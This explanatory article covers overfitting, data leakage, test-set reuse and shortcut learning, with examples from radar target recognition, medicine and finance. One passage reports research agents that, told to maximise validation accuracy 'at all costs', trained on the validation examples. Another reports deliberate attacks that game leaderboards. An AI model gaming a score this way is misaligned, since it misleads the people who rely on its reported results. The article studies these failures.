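# Overfitting in operational AI systems: why models trained on narrow data fail in deployment and how to detect it

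## How a model is trained and tested, and what overfitting means

Overfitting occurs when a statistical model, such as one behind a modern AI system, matches the data its developers built it on but does worse on other data. Statisticians use the word only when the cause is that the model has fitted chance patterns in a limited sample. Writers on defence and other applied fields often use it for almost any model that did well in development and badly in service. The distinction matters because more data of the same kind fixes overfitting in the statisticians' sense but does not fix most of the other failures.

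### Training, validation and test sets

Most image recognisers, and many other systems in military, medical and financial use, are supervised models. Developers build them from examples that each pair an input, such as an aerial photograph, with a known answer, or label, such as "truck". The model is a formula that predicts a label from an input using adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. During training, the computer searches for good parameter values. It runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how far the predictions are from the labels (the loss), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this step many thousands of times. The usual version of this procedure is stochastic gradient descent.

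A low error on the training examples does not show that a model will work on new ones. A lookup table that stored each training photograph with its label would make no errors on those photographs but would be useless on a new one. Developers therefore split their labelled examples into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters and the validation set to make the choices that training leaves open, such as how large to make the model, when to stop training and which of several candidates to keep. These two sets together are the development data. Developers keep the test set out of this process and use it at the end to estimate how well the finished model performs.

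The validation score cannot serve as that final estimate, because picking the best of many candidate models tends to favor a lucky one. Fleuret's *Over and under fitting* illustrates this with a job interview of ten yes/no questions. An applicant who guesses every answer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score. If 1,000 applicants all guess, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 62%.

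The standard theory, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) review in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, justifies trusting a test score by assuming that every example, old or new, is an independent draw from one fixed but unknown probability distribution, P. This distribution is the source of the development data. The model's error rate on the source, R_P, is the probability that it misclassifies a random draw from P. Developers can't observe R_P directly, so they measure R_test, the share of test examples that the model gets wrong. If those examples are fresh draws from P, R_test and R_P differ only by chance. For 10,000 test examples, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, put the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at no more than one percentage point either way. With 100 examples and an accuracy of 90%, the interval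 is about six points either way.

When a developer shuffles one collection of data and splits it into training, validation and test sets, all three share everything that shaped the collection, including the places, the season, the sensor and the instructions given to labelers. The test score therefore supports claims only about more data from the same source. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a US National Academies study for the Air Force, concludes that performance figures are valid for military operations only if the data represent the defined conditions of deployment. The study distinguishes soundness (each example is a legitimate input) from completeness (the examples cover the inputs that can occur), and completeness is much harder to achieve.

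### Ten noisy points

Curve fitting is a simple way to show overfitting in the strict sense. In a programming tutorial, Lukoševičius (2017) generated points from one period of a sine wave, which ranges from −1 to 1, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Lukoševičius used ten points for training and another ten for validation, then fitted polynomials of every degree from 0 to 9 to the training points, choosing the coefficients that minimized the total squared error.

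The fitted straight line is roughly y = 0.91 − 2.17x. It underfits, meaning it is too rigid to follow the wave, and its coefficients imply a typical error of about 0.5 on new points from the same source. The polynomial of degree 9 has ten coefficients, one for each training point, so it can pass through all ten points exactly. Its training error is zero, but its typical (root-mean-square) error on the validation points is about 1,351.

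That figure is so large because two of the ten training inputs happen to lie within 0.00003 of each other, near x = 0.156, and the noise put them at different heights. A curve through both has to climb almost vertically between them, which makes it swing far out of range elsewhere. Most other draws would give a much smaller error, but the mechanism would be the same. The polynomial has reproduced the noise in its ten training points, and the next ten points have different noise. The validation error is lowest at degree 4, and the curves of degrees 3 to 5 lie closest to the true wave.

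In the textbook account, error on new data falls as models become flexible enough to fit the pattern that rigid models miss, then rises as they start to fit the noise too. For decades, practitioners used this U-shaped curve to choose model size.

### Why large networks can fit everything and still predict

Large neural networks seemed to break the rule. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with about 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. It labelled every training picture correctly and still got 85.75% of the test pictures right. They then replaced the training labels with random ones, so that there was nothing to learn, and trained the same network again. It memorised the training pictures, again scoring 100% on them, but got only 9.78% of the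 test pictures right, about the same as guessing. The network could have memorised the real data too, and a perfect training score did not distinguish the two cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, rightly draws a narrow conclusion: the range of patterns an architecture can fit does not explain why such networks succeed on new data. The result does not show that they fail on it.

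Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the U-shaped curve. They fitted models of growing size to 10,000 handwritten digits. Test error fell, then rose to a peak at the size where the model could just fit every training example, and there the model had no predictive ability at all. Past that size the error fell again, below its earlier minimum, a pattern called double descent. They explain that a model at the peak has barely enough freedom to pass through the data, so its curve has to bend sharply to reach every point. A much larger model can pass through the same data in many ways, and the fitting procedure favours a smooth one. In their example with ten points, the fitted curve with 4,000 adjustable terms was visibly smoother than the one with 40, and the overall size of its coefficients was less than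 a quarter as large. Lukoševičius's polynomial, with ten coefficients for ten points, is at the peak of the error curve.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this is still a mystery. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that it never was. Researchers had described double descent by 1989, and a simple linear model shows it too. A polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise perfectly, as the network with random labels did, and still describe structured data reasonably well if the fitting procedure penalises higher powers more heavily. Wilson also cites a long-standing type of theorem that limits the error on new data to the training error plus a term that grows with the size of the compressed model and shrinks with the number of examples. One such bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions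 of parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues see a gap in explanations based on the simplicity of individual models. How simple a model looks depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no general theorem linking that kind of simplicity to good prediction.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. A compression bound can certify a particular trained network, but it doesn't explain why photographs of ships and trucks allow such a compact solution. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a review from November 2026, reports that experiments show double descent clearly, while a complete theory "remains elusive".

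A perfect training score is not by itself a sign of overfitting, and only held-out data can show whether a model has overfitted. The older lesson still matters, since Wilson notes that many large language models do not have more parameters than training data, and Belkin and colleagues expected the classical curve to apply to many networks trained on very large collections. Both sides of the dispute assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, and add that the puzzle over large networks does not put it in question. Deployment does put it in question, because the new data may come from a different source.

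### The two parts of the operational gap

Let Q be the operational source, the stream of inputs that the model meets in real use, and R_Q its error rate there. The operational gap is R_Q − R_test, the amount by which errors in service exceed errors on the test set. Adding and subtracting R_P splits it in two:

R_Q − R_test = (R_P − R_test) + (R_Q − R_P)

The equation is an arithmetic identity, so it holds for any model. The first bracket is the difference between the measured test error and the model's true error rate on the development source. Sampling luck, leakage (information about the test answers reaching the model during development) and repeated use of one test set to choose between models all contribute to it. The second bracket is the change in error rate between the development source and the operational source. It includes the effects of distribution shift (any statistical difference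 between the two sources) and of shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the development data but are not what the model is meant to recognise.

Suppose a vehicle detector errs on 5% of its test images, would err on 8% of new images from the same collection effort, and errs on 30% of images in the field. Of the 25-point gap between test and field error, 3 points arise because the test understates the error rate on images from that collection effort, and 22 arise because field images differ from those images. Removing duplicate images from the test set might correct the reported error rate from 5% to 8%, but the field error rate would still be 30%.

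Strict overfitting appears in neither bracket as long as the test set is clean. It shows up earlier, as the difference between R_test and the error on the training set. The degree-9 polynomial predicts very badly, but ten held-out points are enough to reveal this, so a developer who checked them would not be surprised later. One who relied only on the training score would be. Reporting a clean test score accounts for strict overfitting but gives no information about R_Q − R_P.

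Recht and colleagues published a version of this identity for the case where researchers build a second test set and compare scores. They subtract in the opposite direction and add a third term for the sampling error of the second set. They also note that when one model's score drops on new data, the drop alone is not enough to identify which part caused it. Separating the parts requires a fresh labelled sample from P to estimate R_P and a labelled sample from Q to estimate R_Q, but the sample from Q is often unavailable before deployment. The two brackets can also have opposite signs and cancel, so a test score that matches the field result is weak evidence that both are small.

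Some developers approximate Q with a separate collection. Thomas Pingel, a geographer at Binghamton University who works on finding landmines in drone images, told R&D World that scores of 80 or 90% are easy to get without what he calls out-of-sample testing, which means testing on images from an entirely separate data collection. Many statisticians would use the same term for testing on any held-out examples, including a random tenth of the original collection. Readers of a test report therefore need to check which meaning the writer intended, because testing on a held-out tenth estimates only R_P.

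### Two meanings of one word

Textbooks and learning theory use "overfitting" in a strict sense. *Model Selection, Underfitting, and Overfitting*, a chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, defines it as fitting the training data more closely than the underlying distribution. This definition compares a sample with the distribution it was drawn from and does not involve Q.

In its broad sense, overfitting means any dependence on features of the development data that do not hold in operation. Defence writing often uses the term this way, for example to warn that too many similar examples will overfit a model and make it misclassify new data in service. Machine learning researchers sometimes use the term loosely too. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports the complaint that researchers "overfit to benchmarks" by building models that exploit artefacts of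 the data. An artefact that runs through a whole collection does not result from chance in sampling, and a test set drawn from that collection will contain it too.

A failure is overfitting in the strict sense if training on unlimited further data from the same source would fix it. Otherwise, the source itself is too narrow, which is the other sense of overfitting.

More training data can correct a polynomial's overfitting within the range the data covers, but not its errors outside that range. *Under and overfitting*, a tutorial from HSF Training, fits a degree-9 polynomial to ten points with noise of standard deviation 0.3, then checks it against 1,000 new points from the same distribution and finds it far too wiggly. Including those 1,000 points in the fit would have nearly eliminated the problem, because the squared error from fitting noise is about the noise variance times the number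 of coefficients, divided by the number of points. Here that is 0.09 × 10 / 1,000, or 0.0009, a hundredth of the noise variance. But with unlimited training points from the sine wave between x = 0 and x = 1, the degree-9 polynomial follows the wave almost perfectly in that range and is still wildly wrong at x = 2.

Military systems can fail in this second way. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a target-recognition program whose initial data came from a sensor looking for a single missile. More of the same data would have done little to prepare it for a different view. The problem is hard to avoid in combat. *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, in Popular Science, quotes a report's claim that battlefield data will always vary more than the limited sample developers use to build and verify a system.

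The thought experiment assumes a model flexible enough to represent the right answer. A straight line cannot fit a wave, however much data it is trained on. This is underfitting, and it already shows up in a clean test score. The thought experiment also requires "the same source" to mean the same mixture of conditions. If the first data were collected in summer, a second collecting trip in winter is a new source, even if the same team flies the same drone over the same fields.

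Failures under rare conditions are hard to classify. If one in 10,000 images from a data source shows snow, unlimited data from that source would eventually include enough snow, so a model's failure on snow counts as strict overfitting. It would not count if the source never produced images of snow. A developer with 5,000 images may be unable to tell which case applies, but in both cases it is sensible to collect images taken in snow rather than another 5,000 from the same source.

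## Leaked and reused test data

Strict overfitting shows up in the score on a clean test set, but many test sets are not clean. Leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches a model during development, for example because a test image also appears in the training set. Adaptive overfitting occurs when developers choose models by their results on the test set, so the winning score is partly luck. This can happen even if no developer ever sees a test example, because each score reveals a little about the answers. Removing duplicates can repair a leaky test set, but developers need to replace a test set they have tuned against too many times.

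### Near-duplicates across the split

Sensors often record the same object many times in quick succession, so a random split puts almost identical examples in both the training and test sets. *YOLOatr* (2025) describes a US Army infrared collection for research on automatic target recognition that includes one-minute videos, at 30 frames per second, of vehicles driving in a circle at 10 miles per hour. A vehicle at that speed moves only about 15 centimetres between frames. If a developer shuffles the frames and keeps 70% for training, about 91% of the test frames will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set.

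*Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (Mital, Malzard and colleagues, 2024) reports that much of the earlier work on this collection sampled frames uniformly. It warns that the resulting scores can be unrealistically high, but does not measure the inflation. Its own test used vehicle orientations at least 50 degrees from those in the real training images. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (Patil, Jain and Krishnan, 2026) found the same problem in VisDrone, a collection of 10,209 images from 288 drone videos. Under a random split, many validation images had a near-duplicate in the training set. Keeping similar scenes on the same side of the split cut this overlap by 98.5%.

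MSTAR, for decades the main public test for recognising vehicles in radar images, has a similar weakness. The best networks now score about 99% on it. Developers train on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test on images taken at 15 degrees. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) notes that the radar imaged the vehicles from almost every compass direction. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) adds that both sets contain exactly the same vehicles, in the same positions, seen from almost identical directions. Most test images therefore have a training image of the same vehicle taken from about two degrees away.

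*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a newer and larger collection whose standard test splits the images 70/30 at random. Shaya (2026) points out in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and a random split puts them in both the training and test sets. The best model in the original paper scored 96.4% on the random split. When the developers trained only on directions between 0 and 60 degrees and tested on the rest, the best score was 29.0%. Leakage can't explain the whole difference, because the second test uses new views and its training set is only about a quarter of the size.

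If *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of pictures of data-centre hardware, were split at random, 75% of its test images would have a near-duplicate in the training set. Collections of unrelated web photographs overlap far less. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found matches in the training set for 1.5% to 2% of ImageNet's test images, depending on how strict the comparison was. But the share of copies does not determine how much the score rises, as two datasets in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of standard time-series collections, show. In PEMS-SF, a set of freeway traffic records, 79 of the 173 test series also appear in the training set. The classifier MiniRocket got all 79 right but only 68.1% of the others, so its overall score of about 83% is some 15 points higher than its accuracy on series it had not seen. In PowerCons, a set of electricity records, 37% of the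 test series are copies, but they raise the score by only about 0.3 points because MiniRocket also got 99.1% of the rest right.

The effect can be large in medicine. In *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022), splitting tissue scans by single image instead of by patient or scan volume raised the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses, by between 0.07 and 0.43. Assigning whole patients, videos or vehicles to one side of the split prevents most leaks of this kind, but engineers do not always think of it. In interviews for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), one engineer described pooling the images from several cars and splitting them at random. A participant in the same study described the symptom of leakage as unexpectedly high performance in scenarios for which the team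 had little data.

### Features that give away the answer

A model can also learn from an input that it will not have in deployment. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a model that predicted hypertension partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. A doctor assessing a new patient would not have that information, and the model would add little if the doctor did. A maintenance model would have the same flaw if it predicted engine failures from a repair code that mechanics enter after the failure.

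A fresh test sample from the same records will not expose this leak, because it contains the same column. The model's error rate on the development source, R_P, is low, and the error rate rises only when the column is empty in service. This kind of leak therefore contributes to the R_Q − R_P part of the operational gap, whereas duplicates contribute to the R_P − R_test part.

Test data can also leak into training if developers fill in missing values or choose the most useful features before they split the data, because the test cases then influence the model. If the training data includes events later than those the model is tested on predicting, the model has information from the future.

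Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers that documented leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 studies. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. It includes all 17 studies in a review of satellite imaging, where the training and test samples were not independent, and 22 of 30 in a review of computer security. The totals cannot be used to estimate how common leakage is, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their count as a lower bound, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

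*(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* examined 12 papers on predicting civil war that had complete code and data, and found leaks in 4. Those were the only 4 that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Nobody could have found the errors from the papers' text alone, which is why the code matters. After correction, the complex models had no substantial advantage.

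Kapoor and Narayanan also count a test set drawn from the wrong population as leakage. The model gains no information about the test answers in that case, so distribution shift is a better name for the problem.

### Benchmark questions in the training data

Language models learn from text collected from the web, where many benchmark questions appear with their answers. Researchers call this kind of leakage "contamination". Searching the training text for exact copies misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders often cannot search the text at all.

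One way to check for leaked test data is to write new questions of the same kind and compare scores. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K, a public benchmark of school arithmetic. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time scored only slightly lower. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops.

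Contamination also affects image models that start from a large general collection. *MMATR-X* (2026), which describes a model for overhead photographs and radar images, compared its training collection with its planned test sets and found no overlap for most of them. The overlaps it found came from SAR-AIRcraft-1.0, a radar collection of aircraft whose original release has duplicates in both its training and test sets. Two later collections had inherited the error. The paper could not always check for a subtler overlap, images of the same place at the same time, because many benchmarks do not record coordinates or dates.

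In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) suggest testing on data collected after a model's training data ends. This rules out direct copying, but the test data will also reflect any changes in the world since then.

### Picking the best of many scores

Adaptive overfitting can occur even when no test data has been copied into the training set. Suppose a developer tests 20 models on the same 400 cases, and each model would be right 80% of the time in the long run. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 points. If the models' errors are independent, the expected best score is about 1.87 standard errors above the average, or 83.7%, even though the top-scoring model is no better than the other 19. With 10,000 test cases, the standard error falls to 0.4 points and the expected best score to about 80.7%. Real models tend to fail on the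 same cases, which reduces the effect. If the correlation between any two models' scores is 0.75, the expected best score on 400 cases is about 81.9%.

A standard bound limits this error for any number of models, provided that developers fix all of them before seeing any test results. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that one model's test error is far from its true error. The union bound adds up these probabilities for k models. Together they guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every one of the k models satisfies

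|R_test − R_P| ≤ √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of test cases. For 20 models, 400 cases and 95% confidence, the bound is 9.1 points. With 10,000 cases it is 1.8 points, and even for a million models it is only 3.0, because k enters through its logarithm.

The guarantee fails if developers use earlier scores to design later models. Suppose a developer submits 400 sets of random guesses to a test with 400 yes/no cases. The developer then reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and submits the majority vote of all 400 sets. The vote will score about 79% on this test, although its true accuracy is 50%. This 29-point error is far larger than the 11-point bound for 401 models fixed in advance.

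In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this type and proposed a defence called the Ladder. The organiser of a competition releases a new score, rounded, only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Even without a margin, fewer than seven of the 400 random submissions would set a record on average, so the attacker would learn almost nothing about the others.

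Bertran and colleagues analysed a stricter version that returns only "improved" or "not improved". Once the training data and any random choices are fixed, each sequence of results leads to one series of models, so counting the sequences gives the number of models to put into the bound. With 50 submissions, there are about 14 million ways to reach a seventh improvement. On 5,000 validation cases, the error bound grows from 2.4 points for the first model to 4.7 for the seventh.

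### How much damage reuse does in practice

The measured damage from reusing test data has mostly been small, although theory shows that reuse can make a benchmark worthless. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after researchers had tuned models against the old ones for almost a decade. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one. If reuse were the main cause, newer models should have lost more, because their developers had more time to adapt to the old tests, but on CIFAR-10 they lost less. The best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older network fell from 93.0% to 84.9%. The models' ranking hardly changed on either benchmark.

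Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images for ImageNet, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. Their evidence does not rule out adaptive overfitting, since inflating every score equally would leave the models' ranking unchanged. But it makes reuse an unlikely explanation for most of the drop, and it shows how much a small change in image selection can affect accuracy.

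Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 from more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data during the competition, and the final ranking uses another part. Bertran and colleagues summarise the result as showing little evidence of substantial overfitting.

These studies infer the effect from old leaderboards. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured it directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, training 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they trained 30 candidates with different settings, then picked one winner by validation score and another by test score. On CIFAR-10, picking by test score raised the reported accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points on average. Both methods picked the same candidate in nearly half of those runs. On MRPC, a much smaller collection of sentence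 pairs, the gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points. Both methods ranked the network designs in the same order on CIFAR-10, while one neighbouring pair swapped places on MRPC.

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers could normalise tuning on the test set if they report it openly. That is reasonable for ranking models, but a buyer often needs to know whether a model meets a fixed requirement. One MRPC model in the study averaged 84.3% with settings chosen on validation data and 85.65% with settings chosen on the test set, so only the second score would meet a requirement of 85%. Fregonara and colleagues also note that 30 random trials are a weak form of adaptation, and that score inflation can build up as many groups reuse one test set.

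AI agents that do machine learning research can run far more trials. Bertran and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus, a language model, up to several hundred attempts on each of eight tasks. The agents saw only their validation scores, which stayed close to their scores on hidden data throughout. Bertran and colleagues suggest this is because successful strategies are simple enough to describe briefly. They passed summaries of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) to fresh agents that had the training data but no access to the validation set. At 38 of 41 stages, the new agents matched the original performance within 5%. A strategy that fits in so few words can't contain much information about the chance features of a validation set.

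The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". At 38 of 102 stages, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data. Many agents trained on the validation examples, which is leakage. The experiment shows that agents under pressure to raise a score will exploit access to the validation examples, but it gives little evidence of how much they could overfit if they saw only the scores.

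Reusing test data can lead developers to accept changes that don't help. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and judged every change on the same evaluation set. Under existing methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. Their method returned only the decision to accept or reject, and required stronger evidence as the search went on. It accepted no false improvements, and its final accuracy was within 0.04 points of the best alternative. The false acceptances therefore did little harm to the end result in this experiment, but they made the record of improvements misleading.

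More detailed feedback makes reusing a test set riskier. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, September 2026) examines benchmarks with several criteria that users can weight as they like. The Ladder works because few submissions set a new record, but with many weightings there are many records to set, since each weighting has its own. For a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of k, the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the test set has to grow with √k in the worst case.

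Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language model benchmarks. Their program submitted thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each question, then combined the rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard released only record-setting overall scores, the attack produced a false winner (first on the reused test but not on held-out data) in 49% of trials on average. This rose to 95% when the leaderboard released task-by-task scores for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. These were deliberate attacks with 2,048 to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. The result still matters for defence testing, because testers usually want separate figures for detections, false alarms, weather and viewing angle, and giving a contractor all of these after every trial reveals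 much more about the test set than a single pass or fail.

### Investment backtests

The reassuring results come mainly from tests with thousands of cases and from researchers who had little reason to cheat. Finance often lacks both safeguards. A backtest measures how a trading strategy would have performed on past prices. Analysts can try thousands of variants in an afternoon, but they have only one market history to test them on, and a good result attracts money.

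David Bailey, Jonathan Borwein, Marcos López de Prado and Qiji Jim Zhu (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how good the best of N worthless strategies will look. They used the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of that return. If every strategy has a true annual Sharpe ratio of zero and the strategies are independent, the expected best ratio in a backtest of y years is approximately

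(1/√y) × [ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)) ]

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The expression in square brackets approximates the expected maximum of N draws from that curve. For N = 20 it gives 1.90, close to the exact 1.87 in the example of the 20 models.

With one year of data and 10 strategies, the expected best Sharpe ratio is 1.57, which many investors would find impressive. With five years of data, the expected best is 1.0 for 45 strategies and about 1.46 for 1,000. In every case, the chosen strategy's expected Sharpe ratio on new data is zero. Where markets tend to reverse past movements, according to Bailey and colleagues, the chosen strategy can be expected to lose money.

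An investor who sees only the winning backtest cannot make this correction, because it depends on N, the number of variants tried, which Bailey and colleagues complain that analysts rarely disclose. A defence buyer has the same problem if a contractor tries 45 versions of a target recogniser on a few hundred test images and reports only the best score. An evaluator who holds the test set and logs every submission at least knows how many times the contractor has used it.

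## Shortcuts, or right answers from the wrong evidence

Even on a test set that nobody has tuned against, a model can score highly by relying on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the development data but is not what the model is meant to recognise. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a network that seemed to recognise cows well but failed on pictures of cows away from grass. When most training pictures of cows show grassland, a model can label them nearly as well by detecting the grass as by detecting the cows.

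### Why training favours shortcuts

The loss depends only on the predictions and the labels, so a correct prediction based on the grass lowers it as much as the same prediction based on the cow. The simplest case is logistic regression, which gives each cue a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Each training step changes the weight of cue j in proportion to

average of (y − p) · x_j

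where y is the label (1 for a tank, 0 for a truck), p is the model's current probability that the image shows a tank, and x_j is the value of the cue. The formula is the same whether the cue describes the vehicle's outline or the ground under it.

Suppose half the images show tanks and the model has two cues, each worth +1 if it suggests a tank and −1 if it suggests a truck. The outline is blurred and is right in 80% of images. The ground is right in 95%, because the collection team happened to park most of the tanks on gravel and most of the trucks on grass. Training starts with p = 0.5 for every image, so the first step raises the weight of the ground in proportion to 0.45 and that of the outline in proportion to 0.30. If the two cues err independently, the weights settle at about 2.9 for the ground and 1.4 for the outline, so the model follows the ground whenever the cues disagree.

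This model will be right on 95% of new images from the same collection. At a base where both kinds of vehicle park on gravel and grass equally often, it will be right half the time. A model that used only the outline would be right 80% of the time in both places, but a developer who compared the two models on test images from the original collection would discard it. With more images from the original site, training would only estimate the same weights more precisely.

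Fitted noise, unlike a shortcut, fails on held-out examples from the same source. In a small experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, so it had not merely memorised the training set. When the shapes appeared elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned their locations. A rule based on shape would also have passed the original test, as would one that counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The error a shortcut causes therefore appears in the R_Q − R_P part of the operational gap.

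### The tank story

The best-known military example of a shortcut is probably a legend. In the usual version, an army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It works perfectly on held-out pictures but fails in the field, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days. The essayist Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the story and found no documented experiment behind them. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled starting it himself at a talk around the 1960s, when he suggested from the audience that a tank-detecting network might only be distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. If his recollection is right, the story began as an unproven objection to a result.

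### Clutter in radar images

Researchers have measured the same problem in radar images of vehicles. The US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory produced the MSTAR collection of such images in the 1990s. It covers ten military vehicles, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a rocket launcher and a bulldozer. *ATRNet-STAR* reports that more than half of the studies in this field still use it. Each image shows one vehicle at the centre of a patch of flat grassland. The vehicle looks bright because it reflects the radar strongly, and behind it is a dark shadow where the beam does not reach. The rest is clutter, the speckled reflection from soil and vegetation.

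In MSTAR, the clutter around a vehicle carries information about whether it is a T-62 or a T-72, which it should not. Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004, and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005, showed that several recognition methods scored well by using clutter shared by the training and test images. As Shaya recounts, they warned against extrapolating from MSTAR results to real conditions. Their warning came well before deep networks became the usual method for this task.

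In 2021, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, blacked out parts of the test images for a network trained to do automatic target recognition (ATR) on synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. Accuracy fell from 98% to 27% with the vehicle hidden, and to 33% with the background clutter hidden. For one armoured personnel carrier, the BTR-70, the network was right on every complete image, on 5% of images with the clutter hidden, and on 70% of images showing only clutter. However, the network had not been trained on images with blacked-out regions, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to their unfamiliarity.

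Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divided the credit for a correct answer between the vehicle (V), its shadow (S) and the clutter (C). They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. It is the average change in the result when a contributor joins, taken over every order in which the contributors could join. For clutter it is

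φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,V) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,V,S) − v(V,S)]

where v is the network's score for the correct class when only the listed regions are visible and faint noise fills the others. Across eight networks that scored between 93% and 98% on the test set, clutter supplied between 27% and 50% of the total contribution. In four of the eight it contributed more than the vehicle. The most accurate network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, also had the largest share from clutter. The exact shares depend on what fills the hidden regions, but clutter was a substantial contributor in every network.

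Li and colleagues traced part of the networks' reliance on clutter to the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the clutter's. This ratio differs between classes, and the differences are nearly the same in the training and test sets. All the scenes are flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect how it reflects radar. When Li and colleagues rescaled the clutter so that the ratio varied at random within the same range for every class, the contribution of clutter fell, but the larger networks still used its texture.

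### Recognition without the vehicle

Shaya tested how well a network performs when the vehicle is hidden. Shaya blanked out a square containing the vehicle in both the training and the test images, so the blank area would not be new at test time. A second version kept the square and blanked out everything else. The square was the same size for every vehicle in a collection, so it didn't reveal the vehicle's size. The network was ConvNeXt-Small, pretrained on ordinary photographs, and each figure below is the average accuracy of three training runs.

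| Test images | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, training scenes | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the network classified 73.3% of images correctly when it could see only a frame 16 pixels wide around the edge. Blanking out a smaller square raised accuracy only to 74.9%, so the useful information is spread through the clutter rather than concentrated next to the vehicle. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch reached 61.8% on the same frames, so the effect is probably not limited to large pretrained networks.

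The National University of Defense Technology in China built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR, which its paper criticises for a "pseudo-correlation between target and background". ATRNet-STAR covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene: city, factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil. This variety did not remove the shortcut. With the vehicle blanked out, the network still identified its type in 63.3% of test images, 25 times chance. Because vehicles are not always centred, Shaya also trained a network on only the position of the blank square. It scored 5.2%, so placement cannot be the main explanation.

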